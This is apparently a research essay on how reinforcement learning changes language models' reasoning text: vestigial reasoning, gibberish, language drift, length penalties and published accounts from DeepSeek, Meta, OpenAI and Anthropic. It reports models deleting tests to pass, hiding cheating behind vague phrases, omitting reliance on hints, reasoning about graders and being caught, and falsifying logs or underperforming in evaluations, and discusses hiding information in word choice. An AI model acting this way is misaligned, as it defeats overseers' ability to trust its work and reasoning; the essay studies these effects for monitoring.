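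Luck matters most on hard problems, because a stray phrase in a rare success is reinforced unusually strongly. If only one of n attempts succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1), or about 7.9 for one success in 64. If four attempts in eight succeed, each gets an advantage of only 1. Meta's report on its CWM coding model, quoted in another comment on 1a3orn's post, describes something similar. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but "it can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially when the model works as a software agent.

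### Reasoning that outlives its use

Caleb Biddulph calls useless text left over from training "vestigial reasoning". In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), he writes that he used to expect reinforcement learning to make every token useful, but now thinks it works more like evolution, which can leave an animal with organs it no longer needs. On this view, a chain of thought contains whatever text was correlated with high reward during training, and the final model may not use it.

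His main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* by Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), who describe their work as incomplete. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide on loan applications and rewarded it for following a simple rule that it wasn't told, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model learned to follow the rule but rarely mentioned nationality in its reasoning.

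In Biddulph's explanation, an attempt that mentions wanting to approve a Canadian is at first more likely to end in approval, so training reinforces the mention. Meanwhile, the network also learns to go directly from "Canadian" in the application to "approve", with no written step between. Once it does this reliably, mentioning nationality brings no extra reward and training stops favouring it. The model tends to keep whatever mixture of stated and unstated reasoning it has by then. Biddulph thinks this could also explain an Anthropic result in which outcome-based training made models somewhat more likely to mention that they had used a leaked answer, but the improvement soon levelled off.

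If Biddulph is right, the trained model should do nearly as well without its reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing the model to start with its recommendation. Its decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.6% without it. That rose to 81.3% when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

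That is a generous reading. If the rule approved half the applicants, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing. Some of the lost advantage may have depended on the text. For example, Biddulph himself mentions that the model might write some indicator for Canadian applicants and use it when giving the answer.

Arditi and colleagues provide better evidence that training selects reasoning by how well it correlates with reward. They compared training on a rule that approves applicants with a positive net income to training on the reverse rule. Before training, a model that mentions income usually treats a higher income as better. This leads to correct decisions under the first rule, so training reinforces it. Under the reverse rule it leads to wrong decisions, so attempts do better if they ignore income, play it down as "only a small surplus",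 or focus on something else, such as the applicant's master's degree. Across the attributes tested, training tended to increase mentions of an attribute if using it initially correlated with correct answers, and to reduce them if it didn't. The resulting reasoning can be very misleading without containing any hidden code.

Biddulph applies the same idea to an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to pass programming tests by deleting them. When OpenAI trained the model only on outcomes, its reasoning stated the plan briefly. When OpenAI also penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model wrote a long apparent attempt at the problem, followed by a vague phrase such as "test adapted to behavior", and then deleted the tests. Biddulph at first took the long attempt for a hidden code. He now suspects, though he calls this speculation, that it was left over from early in training,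 when the model would try to solve a problem, fail and only then delete the tests. Runs that did this without mentioning the cheating would have kept their reward, so the long opening would have survived even after the model no longer needed it.

A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that such text would last if training was purely outcome-based, penalised length and included the kinds of input researchers later tested the model on. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove the text, but he advised against one because it would also reward the model for packing hidden meaning into fewer words. With such a penalty, the model in the loan task would probably write nothing. He argued that the existing text gives some evidence, though unreliable, of how the model once approached such cases. If he is right, reasoning can have some value to an overseer even when the answer doesn't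 depend on it.

Most arguments about what training reinforces, including Biddulph's, are qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, instead introduces a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper is mainly about misaligned traits, but one can also ask which pressures make a useless phrase more common.

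Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of attempts, and that 15% of attempts with the phrase succeed, compared with 12% of those without it. If training simply kept the successful attempts, the phrase's share would rise to about 24%. This increase would occur whether the phrase helped or merely tended to follow a good step. To find out which, researchers would have to compare continuations from the same point with and without the phrase.

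### Six explanations for strange text

Copying the reference model produces text that looks normal, and the vestigial reasoning in Biddulph's examples is also easy to read. But some reasoning is plainly strange, as when OpenAI's o3 model wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" in the middle of a chain of thought. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous blogger, lists six possible causes of such text, several of which could operate at once.

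The table lists each mechanism with its predictions about what happens if someone removes the strange text, whether that text comes in blocks, and how often its words occur. A dash means that 1a3orn makes no prediction. The last row adds the copying of a reference model, with predictions that follow from the formula.

| Explanation | Mechanism | Removing the text | Clustering | Word frequencies |
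|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Words take on new senses, or languages blend, because this helps the model reach correct answers | Large loss of performance | – | Probably follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law |
| Accidental by-products ("spandrels") | Training reinforces useless text that happened to accompany good reasoning | Little or no loss | – | Need not follow the law |
| Clearing the context | Filler puts distance between the model and a line of reasoning that was going nowhere | Some loss, or at least fewer problems solved over repeated attempts | Large blocks | Need not follow the law |
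| Deliberate obfuscation | The model writes strangely to hide its reasoning from people | – | – | – |
| Undirected drift | Usage wanders because nothing holds it to human language | – | – | – |
| Conflicting learned habits | Two habits that work separately interfere when a question triggers both | – | – | – |
| Copying the reference model | A KL penalty favours the reference model's wording wherever wording doesn't affect the reward | No loss | Wherever the reward no longer depends on the wording | Same as the reference model's |

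The Zipf–Mandelbrot law says that a word's frequency in human languages falls predictably with its rank. In the simplest version, the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, and the third a third as often. 1a3orn expects any working language to follow the law because it seems to result from very general principles. But the same principles might apply to useless text, so following the law is only weak evidence that a text is a working language. Text copied from the reference model would come close to the law, because that model imitates human writing well. A clear departure from the law would be more informative, as it would count against the idea of a new language.

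Clustering doesn't show whether filler is useful, either. In 1a3orn's example, a model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, then writes "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back" and goes on to answer. The repetition might help by clearing the context. Recent text strongly influences what a model writes next, and no single token makes the model ignore that text, but 100 or 1,000 tokens of filler may weaken the influence of the earlier reasoning. If this is why models write filler, those that use tools should write less of it, since the tools' output already breaks up the text. But another commenter points out that language models tend to repeat themselves. One accidental repetition makes the next more likely, so useless filler could also come in clusters.

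Removing the strange text is the most direct test, but a drop in performance has more than one possible explanation. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 experiment by Jose in which removing illegible passages hurt performance considerably, and they infer that the model can read those passages. Jozdien, a commenter on 1a3orn's post who was finishing a paper on illegible reasoning, suggests that such tokens may help even if their meaning plays no part in the reasoning. Each extra token gives the network another pass of computation, whatever the token is. Removing the tokens also leaves the model with text unlike any in its training data. Jozdien therefore expected removal to reduce performance slightly. No loss at all would be good evidence against the first explanation in the table.

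The argument that models develop a more efficient language starts with small shifts in meaning. 1a3orn, for example, cites o3's use of "watchers" for people who might be reading its chain of thought, though commenters replied that this is close to the word's ordinary sense. In a clearer example from Sullivan and Koller, a 1-billion-parameter model that they trained on school mathematics referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog, which the problem never gave.

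A commenter called MattN argues that a model could also carry extra information in ordinary words. Choosing one of eight adjectives to describe a plan, such as "firm", "robust" or "sound", could encode three bits, and no reader would notice. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to invent a code when it can use those differences. 1a3orn also points to research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has, and that models have difficulty reasoning in hidden codes even when researchers try to teach them.

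1a3orn sees no obvious mechanism for deliberate obfuscation unless developers train on the content of the reasoning. If models wrote strangely to hide things, the strange words should be more common when people have more reason to check. But "marinade" is less common in o3's reasoning on puzzles about alignment, where it is 6,943 times as frequent as in normal human text, than on science puzzles, where it is 8,344 times as frequent. This counts against obfuscation as the source of that word, and 1a3orn says the same is true of many others, though it doesn't rule out obfuscation elsewhere.

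If non-human language arises through undirected drift, penalising it should not hurt performance, because it works no better than the language it replaced. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, so 1a3orn thinks drift is probably not the whole explanation. But that reward applied only to language mixing, which may have been useful even if other oddities weren't.

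Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as working, so the proof does not settle the matter. If people get a sum wrong 5% of the time, a model that never got it wrong would count as infinitely far from human language, even if its working were perfectly human. At one error in a million, the drift would be only about 0.5 nats. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift may be entirely in the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, typical human working followed by a correct answer would no longer mean what it appears to mean. But a model could instead write the correct working that people produce only rarely, which would be just as readable.

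There is also evidence for drift. Sullivan and Koller report that separate training runs each develop their own unusual language, even when they start from the same model and use the same data. This is better explained by accident than by a single most efficient language, although several languages could be equally efficient. In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph compares o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" to language drift, because it is hard to see how repeating a word could be more efficient than English.

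Conflicting habits are the least likely cause of strange text that builds up during training. 1a3orn compares them to the Stroop effect, in which people struggle to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. People can overcome this with practice, and training should likewise resolve conflicts on familiar questions. The strange text should then appear mainly on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two difficult subjects, and shouldn't increase much as training continues.

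A habit's role may also change over time. 1a3orn suggests that a strange phrase could begin as an accident, spread because it happens to clear the context, and later become part of how the model reasons. Removing the phrase from the final model's reasoning might then hurt performance badly, even though the phrase did nothing when it first appeared. Or removing it might do no harm because the phrase was once useful but no longer is. Researchers would have to repeat the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training to find out how such a phrase got into the reasoning.

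## Is the shorthand in reasoning text borrowed from people?

Some reasoning text is more abbreviated than strange, with dropped verbs, shortened names and symbols run together. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers often give longer attempts less reward. According to the compression hypothesis, this length penalty pushes a model to pack more meaning into each token until it invents a denser language that people can't follow. Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. But a model could also have learned its shorthand from people, who abbreviate when they take notes.

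### What a length penalty rewards

The simplest penalty, used in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), grows in proportion to length:

r = r₀ − αL/L_max

Here r₀ is the original reward, L is the number of tokens in the response, L_max is the maximum allowed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2 and a maximum of 10,000 tokens, a correct solution of 5,000 tokens scores 0.9 and one of 2,500 scores 0.95. Wrong answers also lose reward for length, so when the model can't solve a problem, it gets the most reward by stopping early.

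Arora and Zanette's 2025 version, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out, penalises only correct answers:

R = c × (1 − α σ((L − μ)/s))

The factor c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean μ and standard deviation s come from the lengths of the correct attempts at the same problem, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If correct attempts average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α = 0.4, a correct attempt of 3,000 tokens scores 0.89 and one of 5,000 scores 0.71. The score compares an attempt's length with the lengths of correct attempts at the same problem, so solutions to a hard problem don't score lower just because the problem always takes long reasoning.

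The length penalty matters most on easy problems. If all eight attempts at 17 × 24 are right, they get the same outcome-based reward, and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, their rewards differ only because of their length, so the whole update favours shorter working.

Not every length penalty has this effect. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) describes a soft penalty meant to signal that the maximum length is near. Such a penalty puts little pressure on a model to compress reasoning that would have fitted within the limit anyway.

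*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that a penalty on the whole response doesn't distinguish informative tokens from uninformative ones. A model can shorten its reasoning by skipping a check, dropping stock phrases or choosing a quicker method. The compression hypothesis requires the model to write more densely instead.

In small experiments, models pushed to shorten their reasoning have mostly done so by taking shortcuts and checking less. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a write-up of a short project by Luc Feron and a colleague, describes training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's length penalty. They saw no degenerate text, but the model wrote "wait" less often per token and took more shortcuts. When they asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one, the original model went through the text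 word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its errors it had considered whole paragraphs at once. *ConPress* (2026) shortens reasoning by a different method, which reduced the checking that models do after finding the solution more than any other part of their reasoning.

Models' reasoning also contains plenty of predictable wording that could be shortened without a new language. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) gave three models 250 new tokens each. Each new token stood for a sequence of tokens common in that model's reasoning, such as a stock phrase. This made the reasoning 8.1% shorter on average without removing any of its content. Fine-tuning on the same data without the new tokens left the length almost unchanged. The effect on accuracy is less certain, since only 3 of the 15 comparisons had enough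 data to show that accuracy stayed within two percentage points.

Shorter reasoning might still leave out what an overseer needs. Feron and his colleague tested this on multiple-choice questions that included a hint, counting only cases where the hint changed the model's answer. As the penalty shortened the reasoning, the share of these cases in which the reasoning openly relied on the hint rose in all three models they studied. For Qwen3-4B under the strongest penalty, the change in length explained less than half of the increase. Arora and Zanette had reported a decrease, but they counted any mention of the hint, even if the model went on to dismiss it. Other researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B with penalties of several strengths and found that compressed reasoning could lose the evidence of a biasing hint even when the models' behaviour on the task didn't change. The effect seems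 to depend heavily on the test, and none of these results required the models to write in a new language.

### Abbreviations that save nothing

In 2026, 1a3orn looked for signs of a new language in the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. In each test problem, the model had to work out the order of several events, each named after an animal, from a set of constraints. Such puzzles are easy to generate in unlimited numbers, so the model had almost certainly never seen these before.

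V3.2 began each puzzle in fairly complete sentences and became terser as it went on. It used forms of "to be" less often and left out the space after punctuation more often, as in "1,2,3,4". Both trends held across the whole text, though 1a3orn calls the measures crude. At first sight, this is what the compression hypothesis predicts.

But the model also shortened the animals' names, which saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Bird" are one token each, as are "Ct" and "Bd". A later passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 after 1a3orn put the full words back.

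Writing "Dg" for "Dog" saves a person a letter, but it doesn't save a model any tokens. The length penalty counts tokens, so a model that invented its own shorthand under that penalty should have kept "Dog". The abbreviations make more sense as an imitation of how people write when working quickly. Biddulph compared them to vestigial reasoning.

This counts against invention, but the length penalty could still have helped to spread the style. Dropping "is" and "are" saves tokens, and training gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If a note-taking style cut the length by 20% overall, even though its abbreviations added 3% back, training would favour the whole style, including the abbreviations. With longer training, the model might keep the clipped grammar but go back to "Dog", which would be better evidence that it was optimising its language to save tokens.

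1a3orn also measured how the text changed from the beginning of an answer to the end, not how it changed during training. A model that imitates text well will write more clipped lines after it has written a few, so some of the trend could occur without any length penalty. Comparing V3.2 with an earlier copy of itself on the same puzzles would help to separate the effect of imitation from that of a length penalty.

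The reasoning occasionally switched into Chinese, for example by using 至少 ("at least") in an English sentence. This is surprising, given the reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the consistency of a 7-billion-parameter model's language stayed stable with such a reward and steadily declined without it. Mistral's early training runs also often produced coherent text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian, and a small reward for using one language nearly eliminated the mixing without hurting performance.

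The Chinese in the reasoning text sometimes contains typing errors, which 1a3orn cites as evidence against the idea that the blend of languages could be the start of a new one. In one example, found by another reader, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing from a list of characters, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. Language models don't type, and there would be no reason for a new language to include this mistake, so the obvious source is text that people typed.

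These errors are rare, and they don't show what kind of text the model was imitating. 1a3orn suggests it was imitating the notes of bilingual people thinking through a problem, but hurried typing of any kind would contain the same mistakes. A model could also borrow a Chinese phrase from people and then use it in a way they don't.

### What token frequencies can show

Another test of the compression hypothesis is to measure how much information each token could carry. If training makes a model pack more into every token, the tokens should become harder to predict. One researcher tested this in a quick experiment on Qwen3 models, using the entropy of the token frequencies:

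H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of all tokens in the text that are v. Entropy is high when a text uses many different tokens and low when it mostly repeats a few.

The researcher gave the same prompts to a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning and to an instruct version, tuned to follow instructions, that was told to think before answering. The first model's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy, which is equivalent to shrinking an evenly used vocabulary by 38%. The reasoning of Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than its own final answers, text from its pretrained base model, and the reasoning of an instruct model, although the researcher had to use an instruct model from the older Qwen2.5 family for the last comparison.

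The result goes against the simplest form of the compression hypothesis, but the researcher called it weak evidence. Text written for users contains varied adjectives and other decoration, which raises its entropy without adding much useful information. Reinforcement learning might remove this decoration first and only later compress the reasoning itself, so entropy would fall and then rise. Testing this would require copies of a model saved throughout one training run. The researcher found no public set of these and couldn't train a model hard enough to produce one.

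A more basic problem is also that token frequencies ignore order, while the information in a token depends on how predictable it is from everything before it. A model that had memorised the text of the Bible would use the Bible's full vocabulary when reciting it, but could predict every word. The entropy of a token given its context can't exceed the entropy of the token frequencies, but it can be far lower.

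Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of each token given its context in the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a related Qwen model. Tokens outside their stock sequences averaged 1.27 bits. In the longest sequences, those of 16 tokens or more, the tokens after the first averaged 79% less, so they were largely predictable once the sequence had begun.

A text can therefore have lower token-frequency entropy than another and still carry more information per token. A string of random digits uses only ten different tokens, so the entropy of its frequencies is 3.3 bits, well below that of ordinary prose. But no digit can be predicted from the ones before it, so each carries 3.3 bits of information, more than twice the average for QwQ-32B's ordinary reasoning tokens. A dense private code with a small vocabulary would look much the same. The Qwen3 result can't rule out such a code, although it does show that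 these models weren't using a wider range of tokens.

Entropy given context would be a better measure, but it captures only unpredictability, so meaningless random digits score high on it. To show that a model had invented a denser language, researchers would also have to show that the model's answer depends on the extra information.

### Human in origin, but hard to read

Shorthand can come from people and still be unreadable. One commenter on 1a3orn's post compared models' reasoning after capability training, but before safety training, to the notes on their own phone. The commenter said the shorthand in those notes had evolved over time and would probably be unreadable to anyone else, though nobody would call it an alien language. Another argued that dense notes to oneself can become very different from explanations to other people while both are still technically English.

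Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes something similar in another family of models. Mythos 5's reasoning is denser than its predecessors', with more jargon and a telegraphic style, and in rare cases a passage is almost completely illegible. The worst case was a card puzzle used in reinforcement learning. In most of its long attempts near the end of training, the model started in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. It usually returned to a more normal style just before using a tool or replying to a person.

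The excerpt that Anthropic published is full of arrows, ticks, card symbols and rows of skull emojis, and it includes the German swear word "verdammt" and a long scream in capitals. Much of this looks borrowed from people, including the skulls and the scream, which don't save tokens. Yet even a reader who knows the puzzle would struggle to follow a few lines. Anthropic presents the excerpt as an extreme example, but it shows that reasoning can be hard to read even when it uses symbols and expressions familiar from human writing.

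1a3orn doubts that inventing a language is ever an efficient way to solve a problem. Lojban, a language constructed to be less ambiguous than ordinary speech, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. When people need new ways to write, as with calculus, they usually add notation to a language they already have. Commenters replied that people also invented formal logic and programming languages, and use them successfully on problems unrelated to communication.

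They also pointed to a pressure that human languages are under and reasoning text is not. People have to understand one another, so a speaker whose usage strays too far gets corrected or misunderstood. Even with that pressure, languages change over generations. When a model reasons under outcome-based reinforcement learning, only the model itself has to be able to read its reasoning, so a new language could develop gradually as each small change in usage builds on the last. This is a reason human shorthand might drift away from human usage, but there is no sign that this had happened in V3.2's abbreviations.

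A drop in performance from a language reward doesn't show whether a model's mixed language was borrowed from people either. Commenters saw DeepSeek's need to correct R1's language as a sign that reinforcement learning was pulling it away from English. 1a3orn answered that the reward would penalise even a model that copied a bilingual person's rough working word for word, and that forcing such a model to write clean English might still make it less accurate.

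The evidence for borrowing is also narrow. 1a3orn read hundreds of chains of thought from several openly available models and found the same human shorthand throughout, but the measurements come from one model on one kind of puzzle. Ordering events is a closed task that requires few new concepts, so a model has little reason to coin terms. V3.2's language reward may also have suppressed stranger habits. o3's repeated use of "disclaim" and "illusions" doesn't resemble the shorthand people use in notes.

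One commenter wanted researchers to train a model to rewrite drifted reasoning in plain language. If V3.2 could continue from the rewrite and perform just as well, its shorthand probably carried little meaning that a reader couldn't recover.

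## What has happened to reasoning text under heavy reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek V3.2's clipped notes are still easy to follow. Other models have moved much further from ordinary prose during long reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of it. The accounts are hard to compare, because some cover a whole training run while others are based on a few transcripts picked for being strange. They also don't establish whether this training normally produces such text.

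### DeepSeek: two languages in one chain of thought

R1-Zero's developers gave it very little guidance on how to reason. They left out supervised fine-tuning because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded only correct final answers and correct use of the tags around the reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

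R1-Zero had still imitated some worked reasoning. Its base model learned from web pages and e-books containing a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

Much of the language that training brought out in R1-Zero was ordinary. Three people listed ten words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". The number of these words in the model's reasoning rose five- to sevenfold during training, and "wait", which had barely appeared at first, surged after step 8,000. The model's attempts also grew much longer, with a jump at step 8,200 when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length, so these words may not have become much more common per page. A partly trained version working on an equation wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." This is the best-known passage of the model's reasoning, and anyone can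 read it, but DeepSeek chose it because it was striking.

The people who trained R1-Zero said its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. These are general descriptions, not rates measured on a defined sample.

To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek started by giving it better text to imitate. The developers had R1-Zero attempt thousands of questions several times each, and kept the attempts with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 therefore began by imitating R1-Zero's reasoning after people had corrected it, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also notes.

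The rewriting changed the voice as well as the language. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek calls the motive "primarily product-driven", saying that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but warns that it may also lead them to trust the model too much. The style makes the text easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

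DeepSeek then added a reward for language consistency during reinforcement learning:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

If the reasoning on an English question runs to 1,000 words and 50 of them are Chinese, the language reward is 0.95. DeepSeek adds this directly to the rest of the reward, in which a correct answer earns 1. On average, writing 5% of the words in Chinese therefore increases the total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. For writing 至少 once in 1,000 words, the threshold is only 0.1 percentage points. If V3.2's language reward works in a similar way, this could help explain why the occasional Chinese word survived.

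The reward for keeping to one language has a much stronger effect on problems that the model always gets right, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and one is 1% Chinese. The mixed attempt gets an advantage of −3.9, the same as if it were the only wrong answer among the 16. If half the attempts were wrong, the same 1% of Chinese would change an attempt's advantage by only about 0.02. The pressure to keep to one language is therefore weakest on problems where the model sometimes fails, which are also the problems where an unusual way of reasoning could help most.

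The formula also measures only what language the text is in, not whether it makes sense. On an English question, a chain of thought that repeated "illusions" a thousand times would get the maximum score.

DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same readable starting examples as R1. Without the reward, the model's language still became less consistent, so the readable examples were not enough to keep it to one language. Scores on a mathematics benchmark were about the same either way, but the reward slightly lowered scores on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek's statement that making the text more readable slightly reduced performance is based on these results from one small model.

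The performance lost to readability is harder to measure in the full-sized model, because R1 differs from R1-Zero in many ways. Fine-tuning on the readable examples cut the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training raised it to 79.8%. The finished R1 scored below R1-Zero on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8% against 88.1%). Some of those gaps could come from R1's extra training in writing and general conversation.

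Even with the readable start and the language reward, R1's output partway through training was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". DeepSeek used that version to generate worked solutions for another round of fine-tuning, removed any whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and kept about 600,000. In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek made the sampling less random because the text otherwise became incoherent. A reward model for harmlessness graded the reasoning as well as the answer. R1's readability therefore came from repeated intervention, and researchers still disagree about how readable the released model's reasoning is.

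### Meta: gibberish that succeeded

Meta's Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter programming model, had much more reasoning to imitate before reinforcement learning than R1-Zero did. According to *CWM* (2025), its fine-tuning data included two public collections of worked solutions that rely on DeepSeek-R1. The data also included the model's own successful attempts at software tasks, which Meta collected over three rounds of reinforcement learning and filtered for quality.

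Meta then reduced the influence of this imitation in two ways. It used no KL penalty, which it found unnecessary once it had another way of keeping the model's attempts varied. It also replaced the special tokens that had marked the start and end of reasoning during fine-tuning with plain-text tags. In early reinforcement learning experiments that kept the special tokens, the model wrote long reasoning from the start and improved slowly. With the plain-text tags, its responses were shorter and less predictable at first, and its final performance was significantly better. Meta attributes this to the new tags letting the model use what it had learned from the examples without being tied to it.

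CWM's gibberish fell early in training but could rise again as training reinforced successful attempts that contained it, especially when the model worked as a software agent. Software agent attempts can run to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens, and the reward depends on the final change to the code, so gibberish in the middle may do little harm as long as the model recovers before it submits.

This happened even though CWM's training algorithm reinforces rare successes less strongly than standard GRPO does. Meta subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, with rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, its advantage is about 2, compared with 7.9 under GRPO (leaving aside an adjustment that Meta makes for length). If half the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 under either method, so in CWM's training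 the rare success counts about twice as much as an ordinary one.

To stop the increase, Meta rejected every attempt that contained even one token meeting two conditions:

- its number in the vocabulary is above 100,000, which puts it among roughly the rarest fifth of tokens
- the model gave it a log probability below −log(128,256) − 2

The second condition means that the model gave the token a probability below about one in 950,000, which is about a seventh of the chance of picking it at random from the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens will almost never produce such an unlikely one. It is much more likely to do so when its probability is spread thinly over a huge number of tokens, as it typically is in Meta's gibberish.

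The rule ended the growth in gibberish and worked better than detectors based on a token's probability and position alone. Meta tuned it to avoid rejecting good attempts, so it probably lets some gibberish through. It applies to every attempt in training, so nobody had to choose transcripts by hand. But Meta describes the rise and fall in gibberish without saying how much there was.

The rule would do little about a strange word that a model has learned to use. If a model has learned to follow "illusions" with "overshadow", it gives "overshadow" a high probability and the attempt passes. CWM's gibberish may therefore be quite different from the odd vocabulary of OpenAI's models.

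### OpenAI: o3 and the GPT-5 family

In a 2025 study on training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals, Bronson Schoen and colleagues looked for words that appeared far more often in o3's reasoning than in a 2017 dataset of general web text. The word "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's reasoning on science questions as in the web text, and 6,943 times as often on alignment tests.

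This method is designed to find the oddest words, and a high ratio doesn't mean a word is common. If a word appeared once in ten million words of web text, 8,344 times that rate would be about once in 1,200 words. One of the researchers denied a charge of cherry-picking, saying the study almost always paired its hand-picked transcripts with randomly selected ones.

Some passages have far more than one odd word per page. In a transcript of o3 working on an organic chemistry question, sensible remarks about the shape of a ring of carbon atoms alternate with "Let's vantage illusions parted" and "Team musicals overshadow". The user who posted it had read a lot of reasoning from different models, and chose it to show how much stranger o3's reasoning was than a competitor's on the same question.

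The same user gave o3 the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and asked it to think until it had figured the phrase out. o3 counted letters, tried synonyms and looked for a cipher. It considered that the phrase might be nonsense, then wrote the same 14-word string 14 times, using only words from the phrase. This was a single conversation, and a model may be unable to explain a phrase that still affects its answers.

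In March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* on OpenAI's alignment blog. They studied o3 at an earlier stage, during part of its reinforcement learning on hard tasks and before any safety training. They tracked its use of the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". The model rarely used these words early in this stage. As training continued, it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the task's scenario, such as whoever might be grading it.

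This is stronger evidence of semantic drift than any single transcript, because it tracks the same words across successive versions of one model. But the model was also reasoning more about grading in general, so some of the change may be in its subject rather than in what the words mean. A person who thought more about grading might also start calling the grader "the scoreboard". Either way, a monitor that searched for "grader" would miss the sentence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these words, whereas "illusions" and "disclaim" stand out immediately.

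The name of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also seems to have acquired a wider meaning. Across their tests, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR, an independent evaluator, had reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to organisations such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

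These results come from five test scenarios. Schoen and Nitishinskaya initially chose them for technical convenience and see no principled reason to group them together. The scenarios mostly pressure the model to cheat, deceive or underperform, so they may bring out more talk of watchers than ordinary work does. A co-author said in a later discussion that the model also reasoned at length about graders and hidden tests in bug-fixing tasks, but hardly at all in very simple coding tasks.

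The early version of o3 repeated itself far less than the released one. According to the same co-author, the loops of "disclaim disclaim illusions" seem to come from later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning text. If that is right, the passages that made o3 notorious are poor evidence of how outcome-based reinforcement learning affects reasoning text.

OpenAI has released only a few full transcripts from the earlier stage, and they are still odd. In one, o3 reasons about the risk of being caught using code and writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The user who tested the phrase about marinade also read these transcripts and found them considerably harder to follow than the reasoning of any other company's model. The user and the co-author also disagreed about "Myself", which o3 often capitalizes mid-sentence. The co-author thinks it frequently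 refers to the writer of the reasoning, as distinct from ChatGPT, which writes the reply. The user saw it mostly as another way of writing "I".

Safety training also changed how often the model wrote about being graded. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming" when it concerns rewards or oversight outside the task's scenario. The table compares o3 at the end of the earlier stage with the released model.

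| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the log test learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write about the grader. The reasoning could be equally readable in both cases, but in the second it would leave out something an overseer wants to know.

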